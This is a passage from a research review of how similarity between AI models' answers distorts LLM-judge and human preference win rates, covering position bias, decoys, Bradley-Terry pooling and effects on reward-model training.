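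Related models tended to succeed on the same prompts. The correlation between their win shares across prompts was 0.35 for versions and 0.27 for sizes, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. The mix of prompts therefore probably explains part of the pooled effect, but how much is uncertain, because each judge saw each menu only three times per prompt, and prompts on which a judge always picks the same answer provide no information about the odds. The interval for the within-prompt mean reaches 0.09, so the true effect could be nearly as large as the pooled one.

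Pooling also has a large effect on other judging data. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Arena prompts and compared its scores with reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 within a prompt, because some prompts get better answers from every model and both sets of scores reflect this.

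*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026) repeats the menu test on a simpler task, in which a model called Jev assigns text to one of several categories, such as the topic of a customer's question to a bank. When the experimenters added a category that resembled a wrong one, it drew probability from that wrong category, and the log-odds of the right category over the wrong one rose by 0.10. Unrelated extra categories raised them by 0.03 to 0.05, so similarity accounts for perhaps half of the shift. The effect persisted when the experimenters replaced the category names with neutral labels such as "Option 37" and moved the names into the descriptions. These options were short labels, though, and long answers can resemble each other in many more ways.

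### How decisively judges separate related answers

The same judges also compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a nested logit to each judge's verdicts, allowing for position bias and for random replies. Converting their λ estimates with k = 1/λ gives these multipliers, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Judge | Version | Size | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.33 (1.15–1.56) | 1.16 (1.03–1.30) | 1.19 (1.03–1.37) |
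| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.49 (1.30–1.79) | 0.97 (0.81–1.19) | 1.01 (0.83–1.23) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.18 (1.02–1.33) | 1.52 (1.32–1.79) | 1.23 (1.01–1.49) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.15 (0.98–1.33) | 0.91 (0.76–1.10) | 1.03 (0.85–1.22) |

For versions, all four estimates are above 1 and similar to the 1.37 from Arena votes. The other columns are less consistent. GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini were more decisive for every kind of related pair, Haiku was more decisive only for versions, and DeepSeek was not clearly more decisive for any. Each column is based on one or two pairs of models, so a peculiarity of the Llamas or the Qwens could change its estimates a lot.

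These multipliers are also pooled across all 200 prompts, because the fitted model gives each answering model a single score. The mix of prompts could therefore raise k for related models, just as it can raise δ. Each judge saw each pair only twice per prompt, once in each order, which is too few judgments to estimate a win rate for each prompt.

These judges' λ values differed between menus of two and menus of three, although the nested logit implies that they should be the same. In pairs, DeepSeek showed no extra decisiveness between two sizes of a model (λ = 1.10), but on menus of three, the two sizes clearly took votes from each other (λ = 0.81). Haiku was highly decisive between versions in pairs (λ = 0.67), but its λ for versions on menus of three was 0.92, not clearly below 1. For three of the four judges, the λ values from pairs predicted choices among three answers less well than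 Luce's axiom did. An analyst who finds a multiplier above 1 in pairwise votes therefore can't assume that near-copies will split votes on a larger menu.

Haiku gave the opposite result when it chose among two sizes of a model and an outsider. λ was 1.21 (1.03 to 1.40), and the larger model took votes from the outsider. Shubatt and Yang's theory of tradeoffs predicts this pattern when one of two near-copies is clearly worse than the other. But the other seven estimates for menus of three are below 1.

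### Comparing similar summaries

The menu experiment uses family relationships to identify near-copies. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how similar the texts are. Four open-weight models summarised 200 science articles from The Guardian, and four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) compared every pair of summaries in both orders.

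At first, the judges chose the longer summary in 74% of decided comparisons. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of the same target length. The longer summary's share fell to 57%, and position became the main problem. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position in both orders, and so a different summary each time, for 24% to 53% of pairs. The rate depended on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

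The flipped pairs of summaries were hardly more similar than the consistent ones, even though one might expect flips mainly between very similar summaries, because a judge that sees no difference has to choose on some other basis. The average cosine similarity, a measure of likeness in meaning that is 1 for identical texts, was 0.876 for flipped pairs and 0.868 for consistent ones. In three of the eight combinations, the flipped pairs were less similar on average than the consistent ones.

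Similarity mattered more when judges could declare the summaries equal. Pairs that a judge called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs in which it picked a winner both times, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. This fits the higher tie rate between related models on Arena, but the judges didn't contribute equally to the difference. DeepSeek never called a pair equal in both orders, and GPT-4o-mini did so only once when the summaries came before the article.

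### Limits of a set of near-paraphrases

Zarei and colleagues describe the summaries in every pair as close to paraphrases. Similarity varied little across pairs because all the models condensed the same article to the same length; the effect sizes imply a standard deviation of only about 0.07. The study had no dissimilar pairs, so it can't show whether judges are less decisive about them. The weak link between similarity and flips could be much stronger over a wider range of similarity.

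The experiment also has no independent measure of which summary is better. A judge may flip because two summaries are equally good or because it fails to detect which is better, and the flip rate alone can't separate these cases. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the verdict when the judge has difficulty detecting a difference in quality. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

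### Why allowing ties often failed to help

On its own, an "Equal" option, which lets the judge declare a tie, increased disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations. For example, with the article shown first, GPT-5-mini flipped on 27% of pairs when it had to choose a winner. When it could declare a tie, flips fell to 13%, but on another 26% of pairs it declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other, so total disagreement rose to 39%.

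DeepSeek almost never chose "Equal", but offering the option changed its choices between the other two, raising its flip rate from 53% to 70% when the article came first. Adding the option also meant rewriting the prompt, so the change in wording could have caused the increase instead.

The researchers had the judges write an analysis of each summary, without naming a winner, before comparing the two on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. They also let the judges answer "Equal" on each criterion. Together, these changes reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging the same criteria without either one. But the judges named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and mostly declared ties. Without human verdicts, there is no way to tell whether those summaries were equally good.

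The remaining disagreement was concentrated on informativeness (a median of 43%, compared with 4% for fluency). Two summaries of equal length can each include facts that the other leaves out, so the judge has to decide which facts matter more. Under Shubatt and Yang's theory, this would count as a tradeoff, which makes a comparison hard even when the texts are similar overall.

### Close in quality

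Many reports of unreliable judges concern the quality gap between the texts, not their similarity. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) groups comparisons by how far apart the two items rank and finds that most inconsistency comes from closely ranked pairs. Even a well-calibrated judge should be inconsistent on those pairs, so a high rate of inconsistency may reflect the choice of pairs more than a fault in the judge.

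Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small open models which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, using only pairs that people had graded differently. Swapping the order of the passages changed the models' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs, and did so more often when the grades were closer. Even when one passage had the top grade and the other was irrelevant, the verdicts changed nearly a third of the time. When the verdicts were the same in both orders, they matched the human grades in 85% to 93% of cases.

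In about three quarters of the contradictory cases, the model gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders, so a high probability for one answer isn't evidence of a large quality gap.

### Winners when separate scores are nearly equal

A judge's forced choice between two answers can conflict with the scores it gives each answer separately. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally defines this conflict as any case in which the pairwise winner has the lower score, or the scores are equal but the judge still picks a winner.

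Near-conflicts of the second kind are common in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), a small experiment with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. For each of 29 questions, the judges compared two good answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and on a typical question their scores differed by 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. But when the judges repeated a comparison, on average only 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common one, though on one question 56% did.

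Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose can produce a winner even when the judge has little or no preference. Position bias could produce some of these verdicts, and scores near the top of a scale leave little room to show a difference. The answers also came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two sizes of the same model. Choice theory predicts that judges will separate such pairs sharply even when their overall quality is close, so the results may partly reflect a real difference that is easier to see side by side. The experiment included no pairs from unrelated models, which could have tested this.

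Landesberg provides evidence that forced verdicts can carry real information, because GPT-5 could often distinguish answers that it scored equally. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so it gave both answers the same score in 60% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same answers directly, it declared a tie in 4%. In the 3,662 pairs where GPT-5's scores were equal but the reference scores differed, its direct verdicts matched the reference 78.5% of the time. This agreement rose from 66% when the reference gap was small to 94% when it was large.

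Under *TrustJudge*'s definition, nearly all of these informative verdicts would count as inconsistencies. But two outputs with equal scores on a coarse scale can still differ in quality by an amount too small for the scale to register.

All of Landesberg's answers came from Llama models, and some pairs were two answers from the same model with the same instructions. The results therefore show that direct comparison works well for related answers. If correlated noise is the reason, direct comparison should help less with answers from unrelated models.

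### Both right or both wrong

Comparing equally correct answers is another way to hold one part of quality fixed. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, had judges compare answers to questions from five benchmarks with known solutions. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not determine the winner.

Remeli and Hardt found that these verdicts were influenced by "echo", their term for a model repeating itself after giving its final answer. To test whether echo caused the preference, they added it to one answer in each of 500 pairs from a set of reasoning tasks, with OpenAI's o3 as judge. When both answers were right or both were wrong, o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time if neither was changed, 29% if echo was added to the first, and 81% if it was added to the second. When only one answer was right, echo had no clear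 effect.

Two answers can thus be equally correct without being similar. Both may reach the right number, but one may then repeat its last line three times. Two wrong answers may have nothing in common. According to the correlated-noise theory, if two versions of a model both tend to repeat themselves, the effect of this habit should largely cancel when a judge compares them. However, the experiment did not compare related with unrelated models.

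Models that repeat themselves also tend to be less accurate, so echo is partly a sign of low quality. This helps explain why the more accurate models usually won even when both answers were right or both were wrong.

### Decoys in hiring and product choice

Researchers have also tested language models, mostly older ones, for the decoy effect, in which a clearly worse near-copy makes its twin more popular.

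In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) offered models a cheap product and a better but more expensive one, then added a decoy that was worse than one of them, the target. They tested GPT-3, T5 and Mistral, and versions of each trained further to follow instructions. The results were mixed. In the instruction-trained Flan-T5, a decoy raised the target's share by 20 percentage points when the target was the cheaper product, but lowered it by 18 points when it was the more expensive one. A general shift towards the cheaper product when there are more options could also explain these figures. In the instruction-trained Mistral model, a decoy raised the share of the more expensive product by 24 points when that was the target, but hardly changed the share of the cheaper one when that was the target.

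A hiring experiment found a more consistent effect. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) told GPT-3.5 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to act as recruiters. In one example, the first nurse had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while the second had six years of decision-making and three of patient care. A third candidate, the decoy, had two years of decision-making and five of patient care, which was less than the first nurse in both areas but more patient care than the second. They showed the candidates in every order and averaged the results.

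In five of six occupations, the decoy made both models choose its target more often than they had from the original pair. The exception was the mechanical engineer, where GPT-4 Turbo showed no effect until the experimenters gave the decoy the same degree as the target. These results violate regularity, so neither Luce's axiom nor the nested logit can account for them. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. A decoy that was worse than both candidates had little influence. GPT-4 Turbo showed signs of the compromise effect, favouring candidates with the most balanced experience.

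The 2026 experiment with Jev did not repeat this result. It tested for attraction, but similar options took probability from each other instead. The tasks differ, though. A recruiter can see at once that two and five years are worse than three and six, whereas one category label is not better or worse than another in every respect. Long answers seem more like the labels, since a judge can rarely be sure that one is worse in every respect. An answer from a much smaller model may be an exception, and Claude Haiku 5.5's choices between two sizes of a model fit this explanation.

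### Ratings next to other answers

Seeing other answers can also affect a judge that rates only one. Guerra, Qu and Hu studied systems in which several AI agents discuss a question before one gives a final answer (*The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, 2026). Six judges rated the same final answer from 1 to 5, once on its own and once after reading six short statements from other agents. These statements were all correct, all wrong or evenly split.

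The statements changed the ratings, but in opposite directions for different judges. On a benchmark about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when the other agents were right and lower ones when they were wrong. Four judges did the reverse, including GPT-4o and the more recent GPT-5.4-mini, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. The reverse pattern resembles a contrast effect, in which an answer looks better next to worse ones. But Guerra and colleagues' model doesn't account for whether the rated answer agreed with the other agents, so it can't separate contrast from, say, a penalty for disagreeing with a correct majority.

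An evaluator who averages these judges' ratings could see little change even though most of the ratings moved. Asking for scores instead of choices may not avoid menu effects either, because when a judge scores several answers in the same prompt, each score may depend on the other answers. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt prevents this but loses the direct comparison that worked so well for GPT-5.

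### Similarities with human judges, and untested questions

Like Arena voters, language-model judges tend to be more decisive between two versions of a model than the versions' scores imply, and some declare more ties between similar texts. Individual judges differ more than these averages suggest, and the pattern may not have the same cause as it does in people.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a single model's choices can resemble those of a group of people with different tastes. In every model and data set it covers, strong transitivity fails more often than a single score for each option plus independent noise could explain, and several rankings predict the choices better than one. A judge might rank answers by accuracy on one occasion and by clarity on another. Its verdicts on two near-copies would then agree more often than its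 verdicts on dissimilar answers, as they do in such a group.

None of these experiments involves rewriting one answer to resemble the other while keeping its quality fixed, and this test is also missing for Arena votes. The experimenter would have to keep the answer's length constant and check separately that the rewritten answer is as good as the original. When Yu and colleagues had a model rewrite passages without changing their meaning, switching to the active or the passive voice had nearly the same effect on relevance ratings, but shortening the passages lowered the ratings.

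Judging each pair dozens of times per prompt, as in Yagubyan's experiment, would also give a win rate for each prompt and show whether the pairwise multipliers remain when prompts are analyzed separately. It is also unclear whether judges that reason before choosing would show the same effects, because all four judges in the menu experiment replied with a single letter. Zarei and colleagues found that writing an analysis first could change how often a judge declares a tie and how often it contradicts itself.

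## How similarity can distort win rates between alignment methods

Researchers often use win rates to compare alignment methods, which are procedures for training a language model to behave as people want. Most methods start from an existing model, which some change slightly and others a lot. If judges are more decisive when two models write almost alike, a method's winning margin depends partly on how much it changed the model. How much this matters depends on whether the researcher compares two systems directly, compares each with a fixed baseline, or fits scores to many pairs at once.

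### Direct comparisons

A direct win rate needs no correction for similarity. If judges prefer a new version of a model to the old one in 65% of decided votes, comparable judges should prefer it about 65% of the time on comparable prompts. Position, length and other biases can still affect the figure.

It is a mistake to treat win margins as measures of progress and compare them across different pairs of models. With the multiplier of 1.37 from Arena votes between versions, a 65% win rate between two versions of a model reflects the same quality gap as a 61% win rate between unrelated models. A lab whose update beat its predecessor 65% of the time may therefore have made less progress than a lab whose redesigned model beat its own predecessor 63% of the time.

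A researcher can find out which of two methods is better by comparing their answers directly. The multiplier changes the size of the margin but not its sign, so the better method still wins more than half of the decided votes. However, ranking ten methods this way takes 45 comparisons, while comparing each with a baseline takes ten.

### Comparisons with a fixed baseline

The baseline is often the model that training started from. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, uses a judge model to compare the tuned model's answers with the base model's in both orders. A model wins only if the judge picks it both times, and any other result is a tie worth half a win. Such a win rate fairly describes how one method compares with the baseline, but it can mislead readers who use it to rank methods that differ in how much they resemble the baseline.

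In a hypothetical example, method A stays close to the baseline and method B moves far from it. Each method's true gap is its lead over the baseline in log-odds, on the scale used for unrelated models. The multipliers and tie rates come from version pairs and unrelated pairs on Arena.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True gap over the baseline | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier k | 1.37 | 1 |
| Win rate, ties dropped | 63.4% | 62.2% |
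| Share of ties | 44% | 35% |
| Win rate, ties as half wins | 57.5% | 58.0% |

B is better, but A has the higher win rate when ties are dropped, because A's log-odds against the baseline are 1.37 × 0.4 = 0.548 and B's are 0.5. The table correctly shows that judges who pick a winner choose A over the baseline slightly more often than they choose B over it, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that A is better than B. If A and B are as dissimilar as two unrelated models, judges who compared them directly would prefer B 52.5% of the time.

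Counting ties as half wins restores the right order here because A ties more often, which pulls its win rate towards 50%. But the two distortions only partly cancel. If A's true gap were 0.45, its win rate would be 58.4% with ties as half wins, again putting it ahead of B. The order reverses when A's true gap is between about 0.37 and 0.5 if ties are dropped, and between about 0.43 and 0.5 if they count as half wins.

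When a method makes the model worse, similarity lowers its win rate. If the true gaps were −0.4 for A and −0.5 for B, A would win 36.6% of decided votes and B 37.8%, so the less harmful method would look more harmful.

On a benchmark of 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval, the difference between the two win rates would have a standard error of about three points, so a one-point difference in a single test could not establish which method ranks higher. Using more prompts would reduce this error but not the effect of similarity, which raises A's win rate from 59.9% to 63.4% in this example.

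The problem could also affect how researchers tune a single method. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard form of training, which rewards the model for good answers but penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Researchers choose the weight of the penalty, and a heavy penalty keeps the tuned model close to the baseline. If k rises with closeness, a test against the baseline would make models trained with a heavy penalty look better than they are, as long as they improve on the baseline at all.

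### Tuned models and their starting points

No published study appears to have measured k for tuned models against their own starting points, so the 1.37 in the example is taken from another setting. The order reverses only if A's multiplier is above 1.25.

The nearest evidence comes from MultiPref, the set of human judgments with planned pairings. It includes Meta's chat version of Llama 2 and Tulu 2, a family of models that other developers fine-tuned from Llama 2. These models share a starting point, but neither was tuned from the other. Bakshi and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 1.18 for these pairs, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.41. The estimate was 1.07 among crowdworkers and 1.35 among experts. A multiplier of 1.18 would give A a win rate of 61.6%, just below B's, while one near the top of the interval would put A ahead. In the summarisation data from 2020, pairs of versions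 of one model had a multiplier of only 1.05, but those pairs weren't limited to a tuned model and its starting point.

Similarity also depends on the starting model. A model trained only to continue text may ramble or ignore the request, so a chatbot tuned from it would resemble it much less than one chatbot version resembles the next. If the starting model is already a chatbot and the training is light, the original and tuned models may be more alike than successive versions on Arena typically are.

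A researcher could measure the multiplier by also comparing the baseline and each tuned model with a set of unrelated models, then applying the shared-opponents check that Bakshi and colleagues used on Arena.

### Changing similarity without changing the models

An experiment on random sampling shows more directly that a win rate depends on how answers are paired as well as on how good each system is. A language model picks each token partly at random, and two models being compared normally use separate random numbers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same random numbers. Each model still produces the same answers with the same frequencies, but the answers of similar models match more often.

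On a benchmark with correct answers, this does not change the expected difference in accuracy. The difference between two averages does not depend on which answers are paired. It only makes the estimate less noisy when the two models tend to succeed together:

variance with separate randomness = variance with shared randomness + 2 × covariance of the two scores.

The shared noise cancels, as it does in Thurstone's model. In the experiments, sharing the random numbers cut the samples needed by up to 75%.

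Cancelling noise can change win rates even when the average gap between two models stays the same, because win rates record only which answer is better, not by how much. Suppose the average gap is half a standard deviation of the noise in each model's answers. Under Thurstone's model, the better model wins 64% of the time if the noise is independent and 69% if it has a correlation of 0.47. Sharing the random numbers can also create ties. Two identical models would give the same answer every time, so a win rate that counts only outright wins would fall to zero for both.

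Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that shared and separate randomness can lead to different win rates, and even different rankings of three or more models, however many samples the researcher collects. They also find different win rates when a strong language model judges answers by Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to Arena prompts. Their experiment does not estimate k, because shared randomness changes both ties and the balance of luck at once. But the difference in win rates cannot be due to quality, because neither model's quality changes.

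### Other reasons why the baseline matters

A ranking can change with the baseline for reasons unrelated to how similar the answers are. The largest test of baselines is in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026). Five judge models compared every pair of 22 systems on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. The researchers then used each system in turn as the only baseline and checked how well the resulting ranking matched the ranking from all pairs.

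Mid-strength systems made the best baselines, and the strongest and weakest made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 when the baseline was Google's Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, and 0.82 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 systems. The choice of baseline affected agreement with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge did.

The cause is saturation, since o3 beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts can't be used to compare the others. A prompt helps to separate two systems only if they get different verdicts against the baseline. This happened in 45% of cases with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the best baseline on this measure. If one system does better on 55% of the prompts that separate it from another, detecting this reliably takes 617 such prompts. That means about 1,000 prompts in total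 with o3 Mini and nearly 1,400 with o3, both more than the benchmark's 750.

Saturation depends on strength, so two systems that write nothing like o3 can both lose to it on every prompt. More prompts generally help with saturation, though the ranking based on o3 remained poor even with all 750. Similarity to the baseline would instead systematically favour particular systems. Choosing a middling baseline, as advised, therefore doesn't address similarity, and could make its effect worse if the baseline is a near-copy of some contestants but not others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test for this, but others could do so using the about 900,000 judgments they released, which include many related models.

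Their advice for alignment research avoids the problem, whatever its cause. When a paper proposes a new training method and one system is the natural comparison, they recommend comparing those two directly and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. With up to three systems, they recommend comparing every pair, since this requires no more comparisons than testing each system against an outside baseline.

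Inconsistent judges also change rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 systems as the baseline on AlpacaEval, only 20% of systems kept the same rank in all the resulting rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a tiny difference in win rate can swap two neighbouring systems. But the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also had circular preferences on some prompts, especially when position affected its verdicts. They also occurred on some prompts where it gave the same verdicts in both orders, so position bias was not the only cause.

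The example that Xu and colleagues highlight is hard to attribute to family resemblance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons with each other evenly, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. The two OpenAI models are related, but a similarity multiplier has no effect on an even result. Neither is related to Claude, so family labels predict the same win rate against it for both. Similarity could explain the difference only if GPT-4 Turbo's answers resembled Claude's more closely than GPT-4o's did.

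### Pooled scores

Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to many pairs reduces the influence of any one baseline. But when the product rule fails, the best-fitting scores can put systems in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Judges favour the better answer in every pair, but much more decisively between B and C than in the other two. The table uses one of the cases that Xing describes and assumes that each pair gets the same number of votes:

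| Pair | Votes for the first answer | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The fit ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B and A to C. When every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks systems by their average win rate. A averages 60%, while B averages 64% because of its large margin over C.

The result also depends on how often the researcher compares each pair. If half of all votes were between A and B and the rest were split equally between the other two pairs, the same preferences would put A first, because their direct comparison would count for more in the fit.

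Xing's example is about uneven attention, not similarity. It also depends on a decisiveness multiplier for B and C that is ten times as large as the one for A and C. The multipliers from Arena can reverse only close contests. Suppose B and C are versions of one model with a true gap of 1 and a multiplier of 1.37, and A is an unrelated model that is 0.05 better than B. Judges prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 74% and B to C 80%. B again has the higher average, 64% against 63%. With the same gap between B and C, A would rank first if it beat B more than about 52% of the time. A weaker relative in the pool can therefore inflate a model's pooled score, but only slightly unless the two are compared often.

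Similarity distorts win rates only slightly on Arena, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues adjusted the 2023–24 leaderboard for family relationships, the average model moved by 2.2 Elo points and the largest move was 8. Ranks changed by at most three places, and no two related models swapped order. Eight points is slightly more than the top model's lead on Arena in November 2026, but it changes an expected win rate by only about one percentage point. In the 2025 release, an adjustment based on the similarity of the answers moved some models by up to 21 points, or about three percentage points. The models that moved most were those whose answers were unlike other models' answers.

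The leaderboard's order is therefore fairly reliable, but the head-to-head odds implied by its scores are less so. For related models, plain scores gave log-odds about 9% too close to zero on held-out 2024 votes. The problem could be bigger in a research paper that pools ten variants of one starting model than it is in Arena, because every pair in the paper is related to some degree. If all the pairs were equally similar, the scores would only be rescaled by a common factor and the order would stay the same. The order could change if some variants are much more similar to each other than others are.

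### Near-copies in the pool

Pooled scores can also change when someone adds a copy of an existing system. In Xing's example, suppose an exact duplicate of B joins, and every pair again gets the same number of votes. A now faces both B and its duplicate, and its average stays at 59.9%. B wins half the votes against its duplicate, which lowers its average to 59.4%. A moves into first place, although the duplicate adds no information about A, B or C.

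Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study this problem in reward models. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an output leaves existing scores almost unchanged and gives the near-copy almost the same score as the original. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this test when it pools different people's preferences. To illustrate this, they had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three groups of readers, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored descriptions about romance highest. After the researchers added near-copies, it scored those about art highest.

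The scores in the Paris example change because readers have different tastes. One score per description cannot represent all their choices, and adding near-copies changes which choices count most. If all votes followed one Bradley-Terry model, adding near-copies would not change the relative scores, given enough votes. The failure can occur even if readers are not especially decisive between near-copies. The researchers built the example to show that the problem is possible, and they do not estimate how common it is in real training data.

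*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, adds that comparisons among near-copies provide little new signal, since preferences between them are often idiosyncratic. This is reasonable when the goal is to learn what people value across all possible answers, but less so when a developer is choosing between two versions of a model and needs to know about the small differences between them.

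### Deciding whether to release a new version

Bakshi and colleagues simulated this decision. For each of 66 pairs of related Arena models, they treated the later one as new and gave it a fixed number of decided votes. In one condition, all the votes were direct comparisons with the older model. In the other, they were comparisons with unrelated models, and the researchers used the resulting Bradley-Terry score to calculate the win rate over the older model. The table shows the typical error in that win rate, in percentage points:

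| Decided votes | Votes against unrelated models | Direct votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

About 260 direct votes reduce the typical error to three points. It takes about 1,000 indirect votes to match that, and collecting more helps only slightly, because a bias of about 2.5 points remains.

Direct votes between two versions help even apart from this bias. The information a vote provides about the quality gap rises with the square of the multiplier, so a direct vote provides nearly twice as much information (1.37² = 1.88) as a vote against an equally strong unrelated model. The simulation assumes that the estimated multipliers are exactly right, ignores ties and treats the other models' scores as known. It therefore shows what the Arena estimates imply for a developer but adds no evidence that those estimates are correct.

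Direct votes measure only whether users prefer the new version to the old one. To learn how the new version will do against competitors, a developer still needs votes against them, because the direct margin would overstate the new version's gain.

### Reward models trained on one model's answers

Developers often train a reward model on pairs of answers from the same chatbot, and the Arena results suggest that judges might compare these more decisively than answers from different models. Bakshi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. The multiplier of 1.17 between summaries from one model is inconclusive evidence for it.

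If the hypothesis is right, its consequences depend on the mix of training pairs. Suppose all the pairs come from one model and share a multiplier. The reward model then learns every gap k times too large, which does not change the order of the answers. It does change the later training of the chatbot. In the standard method, the ideal chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β),

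where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Multiplying every reward by 1.17 has the same effect as cutting β by 15%, so the chatbot would move further than the developer intended. A developer who sets β by trial and error would probably compensate without knowing the cause.

Mixing pairs from one chatbot with pairs from different models causes more trouble, because no single scale fits both. The reward model's scale is then a compromise, as a leaderboard's is. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it uses one β for every pair.

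The Arena effect may also apply only partly to reward models. A reward model compares answers to the same prompt, so any part of the effect that comes from two models doing well on the same prompts does not carry over.

Some developers skip the reward model and use a judge's pairwise verdicts directly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the chatbot writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward is its average win rate against the others. This takes about six times as long as training with a judge that scores one answer at a time. The researchers then evaluate the trained chatbot against GPT-4o as a fixed baseline, so training compares near-copies while the evaluation compares unrelated models. A multiplier that is the same throughout the group would not change which answer gets the highest reward. But if some answers in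 the group are much more alike than others, the average win rate could favour the wrong one, as in Xing's example.

### Menus of more than two answers

Near-copies could cause a more serious failure if developers asked people to choose among several answers. Xu, Dong and colleagues argue that standard reward models work reasonably well on pairs only because near-copies can't split the vote when there are just two answers. Their title refers to the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", another name for the rule in Luce's axiom.

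Their argument applies Debreu's objection to training. Suppose 60% of people prefer one type of answer and 40% another, and nobody cares which answer of a given type they get. If people choose between one answer of each type, a reward model correctly scores the majority's type higher. If a second answer of the majority's type is added, those two answers get 30% of the votes each and the minority's answer gets 40%, so a reward model based on Luce's formula scores the minority's answer highest.

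The failure becomes more likely when the chatbot already tends to write what most people want. Suppose it produces the majority's type with probability ζ, and each menu has n answers. The average share of majority-type answers, among menus that contain both types, is

F = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

Luce's formula treats every answer as a separate competitor, so if the two types of answer were equally good, the majority's type would receive a share F of the votes. If it receives less than F, the reward model scores it lower than the other type. For pairs, F is always 50%, so the type that most people prefer scores higher. With four answers and ζ = 0.8, F is 66%, so a type that 60% of people prefer gets the lower score. In simulations with these numbers, the trained chatbot almost always wrote what the minority wanted.

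They then tested the argument with a real reward model and the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, who preferred an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. The judges chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers were on the menu. When each menu had one answer from each model, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher, and it predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. When each menu had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, the reward model favoured GPT-3.5 and predicted new choices less accurately than guessing would. This happened because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the votes, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%.

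This test is close to Debreu's case of perfect duplicates, because the simulated judges had just two tastes and the differences between GPT-4 answers had little effect on their choices. In the menu experiment with language-model judges, answers from related models took far fewer votes from each other than near-duplicates would (pooled λ = 0.86). With that value, an answer that beats an outsider 70% of the time would still get twice as many votes as the outsider after two equally good relatives were added to the menu. The outsider would get more votes only if λ were below about 0.23. Several answers from one chatbot to a simple factual question may be that similar, but long answers from different versions of a model probably aren't.

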